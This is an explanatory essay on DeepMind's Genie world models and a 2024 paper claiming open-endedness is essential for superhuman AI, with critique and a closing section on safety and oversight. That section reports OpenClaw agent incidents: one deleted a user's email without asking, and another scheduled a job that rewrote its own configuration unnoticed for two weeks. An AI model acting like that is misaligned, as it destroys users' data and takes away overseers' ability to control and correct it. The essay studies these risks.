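At first, only a small group of academics and creators could use Genie 3. TechTalks' *The promise and limitations of DeepMind’s Genie 3* (2025) questioned whether such an expensive model would have valuable uses soon. In January 2026, Google's *Project Genie* announced the first public access, through a prototype that lets adult AI Ultra subscribers in the United States create, explore and remix worlds.

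Waymo, the driverless-car company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, has used Genie 3 for driving simulation. A simulator can produce dangerous situations that are rare on real roads and too risky to stage. Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds* describes training in such simulations as completely safe. The practice itself is safe, but errors in the simulator could cause a car to make mistakes on real roads, so the model's physical accuracy matters more here than in a game.

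DeepMind released Genie 4 in October 2026. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, calls it Google's first real-time world model with sound. Gemini Omni, one of Google's Gemini models, helps keep the simulation close to how the real world looks and behaves, while other Gemini models interpret the user's requests and plan complicated events. At launch, only selected testers could use Genie 4. Google has since begun offering it to some AI Ultra subscribers and to software developers.

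Hadsell and colleagues put Genie 4's limit at around a minute of continuous interaction, compared with a few minutes for Genie 3. They also acknowledge that objects can change or disappear, especially in longer sessions or after several complex prompts. Like Genie 3, Genie 4 has trouble with interactions between several agents.

Emulate's three founders, Parker-Holder, Philip Ball and Matthew McGill, are all credited as core contributors to the model, which DeepMind released after they had started their company. Parker-Holder is fifth on the list, among seven people named ahead of a long, mostly alphabetical section. His position may reflect a senior role, but the credits do not list individual contributions.

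DeepMind is also trying Genie 4 with robots. In one example, a Gemini model writes a step-by-step plan for a task and passes it as captions to Genie 4, which then generates a simulation of the robot carrying it out. As with SIMA and the coloured doors, DeepMind has demonstrated this use but not measured a gain from it. Parker-Holder's team started the project to create worlds where agents could learn new skills. Four years later, Hadsell and colleagues still list that use, for agents such as SIMA, under "future applications".

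## Why would superhuman AI need open-endedness, and is the argument sound?

In June 2024, four months after the first Genie paper, Parker-Holder co-wrote *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. It claims that any artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), meaning an AI that can do a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, must be open-ended. The paper offers a definition of open-endedness and an argument, but no experiments. Edward Hughes and Michael Dennis were joint first authors, Parker-Holder was third of eight, and Tim Rocktäschel was last.

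### What counts as open-ended?

The definition involves a system that produces a series of artifacts and an observer who tries to predict them. The artifacts can be anything, such as aircraft designs or successive versions of a Go program.

Suppose the observer has seen the first t artifacts and uses them to predict a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong the prediction is, and E is the average over any randomness in the system. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

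- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here is an invented example of the expected errors:

| Artifacts seen so far | Error on artifact 4 | Error on artifact 5 | Error on artifact 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Errors grow along each row because someone who stops watching finds later artifacts harder to predict, which is what novelty means here. They shrink down each column because seeing more artifacts makes a given one easier to predict, which is learnability. For example, a student who knows only Newton's mechanics would find quantum theory more surprising than Maxwell's equations, but reading the earlier work would make quantum theory easier to follow.

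A screen of random static fails the test. At first, the observer learns that each pixel is equally likely to take any value. After that, nobody can predict a frame exactly, but no frame is harder to predict than any other, so the static is no longer novel. Strictly, it is no longer learnable either, because watching more of it doesn't reduce the error. Switching at random between unrelated channels would bring back the surprises, but having watched the old channels wouldn't help the observer predict the next one.

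The observer also decides which errors count. A research student reading a laboratory's papers, for example, will ignore the font and concentrate on the methods. The only restriction is that the observer must choose the measure of error before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise the observer could ignore the system's output, invent something interesting and credit it to the system.

Hughes and colleagues counted three well-known AI systems as open-ended for human observers, each within limits:

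| System | What it keeps producing | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Go strategies that surprise experts, who can learn from them | It only plays Go |
| AdA | Versions of an agent with more and more skills | Novelty levels off after about a month of training |
| POET | New terrains, paired with agents that can cross them | It runs out once agents can solve every terrain its settings allow |

Read literally, the definition requires endless novelty, which none of these systems provides. The paper therefore also lets a system count as open-ended for a limited time. For AdA, this is about a month, because its tasks are not rich enough and its neural network is not large enough to keep producing surprises.

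### The argument and the proposed routes

The case for the title's claim has five steps:

1. An ASI can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any human.
2. People and societies build up new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
3. An ASI must therefore be open-ended too.
4. A foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data and usable for many tasks, is not open-ended if its training data is fixed.
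5. Training ever larger models on fixed data will therefore not produce an ASI.

Step 4 reuses the reasoning about static. If a model can learn the patterns in a dataset, an observer can in principle learn them too, and the data will eventually stop surprising the observer.

Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that companies periodically retrain their models on new data, so the data is not really fixed. They added that a model can recombine ideas from the text it is given, and that this could become open-ended if something outside the model checks the results. They also did not rule out a dataset good enough to produce an ASI, but thought it unlikely that anyone could efficiently collect one in advance, because people seldom keep neat records of how ideas and inventions develop.

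They proposed combining foundation models with algorithms that keep searching. Earlier open-ended systems struggled to find things that people care about. A foundation model has learned a good deal about what people find interesting from its training data, so it can guide the search in place of a human observer.

They sketched four overlapping routes. In reinforcement learning, an agent could set its own goals. An early example is Voyager, a Minecraft agent whose language model proposes tasks, refines its attempts and saves the skills that work for reuse. A model could also improve itself by criticising and revising its own output. A third route is to generate tasks that stay just within an agent's reach, using the internet or a world model such as Genie as the environment. The fourth is evolutionary search, in which a language model makes sensible changes to a program or prompt and the process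 keeps the best versions. DeepMind's FunSearch found new mathematical results this way.

### Does "essential" follow?

The first two steps don't fully support step 3. An AI could outperform every surgeon, lawyer and engineer without inventing anything. If the range of tasks includes scientific discovery, an ASI has to be better at it than people are, but it could be much better and still eventually run out of discoveries.

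The argument also doesn't distinguish a system from the process that made it. AlphaGo's artifacts were the strategies it produced during training. If DeepMind had frozen the program afterwards, it would have stopped producing new strategies and still beaten everyone. Open-endedness helped make AlphaGo superhuman but wasn't needed to keep it that way. One reply is that the world changes, unlike Go, so a frozen ASI would gradually fall behind. That is plausible for science, but it doesn't show that every ASI must be open-ended from the start.

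The choice of observer is a bigger problem. Hughes and colleagues judged AlphaGo by what human experts find surprising, but judged foundation models by an observer who can model the entire training dataset, which no human can do. They conceded that a foundation model may seem open-ended to people, whose memories are limited, and that AlphaGo's successor AlphaZero would not seem open-ended to someone who already knew perfect play. Both kinds of system may therefore seem open-ended to a human, and neither would to an all-knowing observer, so some of the contrast between them comes from switching observers. The paper's other evidence is that foundation models did badly at planning tasks, but those tests date from 2023 and 2024.

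The title's claim is also hard to defend if the observer is human. The paper points out that an average Go player eventually can't learn anything more from AlphaZero's unusual style, so AlphaZero stops being open-ended for that player. An ASI could likewise stop being open-ended for all humans without losing any ability.

Hughes and colleagues responded to the worry that their definition is subjective by arguing that it becomes objective once someone fixes the observer. The observer could be a person asked to predict the system's output, a language model, or a statistical learner. This makes open-endedness measurable, but it doesn't tell us which observer to use in a claim about all possible superhuman systems.

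### Must a system choose its own problems?

FunSearch made discoveries on problems that researchers had chosen, and a program scored each attempt. Hughes and colleagues acknowledged that such searches focused on specific domains and that extending them to a more general setting was an open problem. But FunSearch shows that AI can make discoveries without choosing its own problems.

Whether that counts against the claim that open-endedness is "essential" depends on what open-endedness means. The formal definition concerns only what a system produces, so an AI that kept producing surprising, instructive proofs would qualify even if people set every problem. On that reading, the claim is close to true by definition for any AI that keeps making discoveries people can follow. In his doctoral thesis, Parker-Holder described a more demanding idea, that a system must find its own problems to keep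 improving. The curriculum experiments support the view that this is useful, but they don't show that it is essential.

### Generated worlds and automated research

Two of the paper's authors have since co-founded companies that match different parts of its programme. Parker-Holder's Emulate works on models of the physical world. Rocktäschel and Jeff Clune co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which is pursuing automated research. Clune also helped create POET and co-wrote the first Genie paper.

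A generated world gives an agent new situations to practise in. In automated research, a system produces new ideas by proposing a change, running an experiment and building on whatever works. Hughes and colleagues expected the fastest path to ASI to be inspired by the scientific method in this way.

Generated worlds and real experiments differ mainly in where the evidence comes from. An agent in a generated world can learn the world model's errors. Real experiments avoid that problem, but the search can be long. FunSearch needed about a million iterations to find a better rule for packing items into bins, according to *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025).

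For generated worlds, the best result so far comes from the small study of seven video games, in which the curriculum mattered more than the world model alone. For automated research, FunSearch shows that the loop can work on a problem with a clear score, but not that a system can decide which problems are worth studying.

### Can people stay in control?

Hughes and colleagues wrote that open-endedness brings safety risks beyond those of existing foundation models. A system searching for new knowledge might discover something dangerous, such as a method that can be used to make both medicines and weapons. An agent that acts in the world might pursue the wrong goal or exploit a loophole in its instructions. Society might adapt too slowly, and systems that are safe on their own might cause harm together.

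Their central demand is that people can understand and steer what the system produces, which they treated as part of the minimum specification for any open-ended system worth building. The definition already requires understanding, because a system whose output people can't learn from is not open-ended for them. But this protects people less than it seems to, since they could understand a new pathogen and still be unable to contain it.

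Steering is harder still, because many open-ended systems have no fixed goal that a designer could adjust, and they are unpredictable by design. The paper suggests putting people in the loop and having the system alert them to unexpected, possibly important results. It does not resolve how to direct such a system effectively without ending its open-endedness, and it calls solutions to the risks of interacting systems "still elusive".

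In a paper first titled *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth and colleagues adopted the 2024 definition and drew a more worrying conclusion from it. Novelty means that an overseer with a fixed amount of knowledge will always find some later artifact harder to predict. Passing a safety check today may therefore be weak evidence that next month's output will be safe. They want continuous testing, limits on how much artifacts can change from one step to the next, and oversight that adapts as the system changes.

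The argument needs one qualification, because real overseers keep learning. In the invented table, an overseer who has seen one artifact has an error of 5 on artifact 4. After two artifacts, the error on artifact 5 is 6, and after three, the error on artifact 6 is 7. This overseer keeps learning but still gets worse at predicting three artifacts ahead. The definition also allows systems for which those errors stay level or shrink, so open-endedness alone doesn't determine whether supervision can keep up.

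Sheth and colleagues also cite incidents with OpenClaw, a software agent that acts on a user's behalf. One agent began deleting a user's email after it lost an instruction to ask first. Another reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The email deletion was an ordinary memory failure and has little to do with searching for novelty. The second incident is closer to the danger they describe, because the agent changed the instructions that were supposed to control it.

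They also claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving two must make the third worse. Their example is OpenClaw's registry of add-on skills, which passed 5,400 entries within 60 days of launch. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it. The example shows security falling behind growth in one case, but it doesn't prove that this must always happen.

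Open-ended methods can also make AI safer. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge this and cite *Rainbow Teaming*, a 2024 paper that Parker-Holder co-wrote. Its method uses evolutionary search to generate many different prompts that might make a language model misbehave, so that developers can find weaknesses before release. Sheth and colleagues argue that the risks still need to be studied despite such benefits.

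Dennis has since been looking for ways to make open-ended systems safe and controllable, according to *Michael Dennis*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. He wants these methods to be compatible with the large-scale systems now driving AI discovery, and he draws on decision theory, game theory and the study of how to specify problems. The profile doesn't report any results.

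### What Parker-Holder has said himself

Eight people wrote the 2024 paper together, so it isn't a reliable guide to Parker-Holder's personal views. His own public remarks are mostly about how to make agents more capable.

Parker-Holder said in Imbue's *Jack Parker-Holder, DeepMind* (2022) that machine learning models seem to have done better every time researchers let them learn more for themselves. But in his own projects, some human design still seems to help. ACCEL's walking robot depended heavily on starting with simple terrain, and the first Genie improved after the team rated thousands of videos by hand to train a filter.

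He has been most ambitious about agents with bodies, real or simulated. On the day DeepMind announced Genie 3, he wrote in a post that the model "could be the key missing piece for embodied AGI" (reproduced in The Express Tribune's *Google's Genie 3 brings AI closer to AGI with realistic world-building*). TechTalks reported that he also told journalists he wanted a "Move 37 moment" for such agents, a reference to a move by AlphaGo in 2016 that startled professional players. The equivalent for a robot would be a useful behaviour that nobody had demonstrated to it, which Genie 3 has not yet produced.

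His comments on risk are brief. The YouTube channel AI Explained asked how agents could be fully reliable if they trained in worlds with inaccurate physics. Parker-Holder and Fruchter agreed this was a real issue. They said simulation can reveal that an agent is unreliable but can't guarantee that it is reliable. Testing for unreliability is a sensible use for an imperfect simulator, although a failure in a generated world could also be caused by errors in the simulator.

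In the Genie 3 announcement, Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that the model's open-ended, real-time generation created new safety challenges, which they did not specify, and gave this as a reason for limiting early access to a small group. Parker-Holder told a16z speedrun only that the most important consideration before a wider release was to develop models and products responsibly. Little is on the public record about his views on AI regulation or on alignment, the problem of making advanced AI act as people intend.
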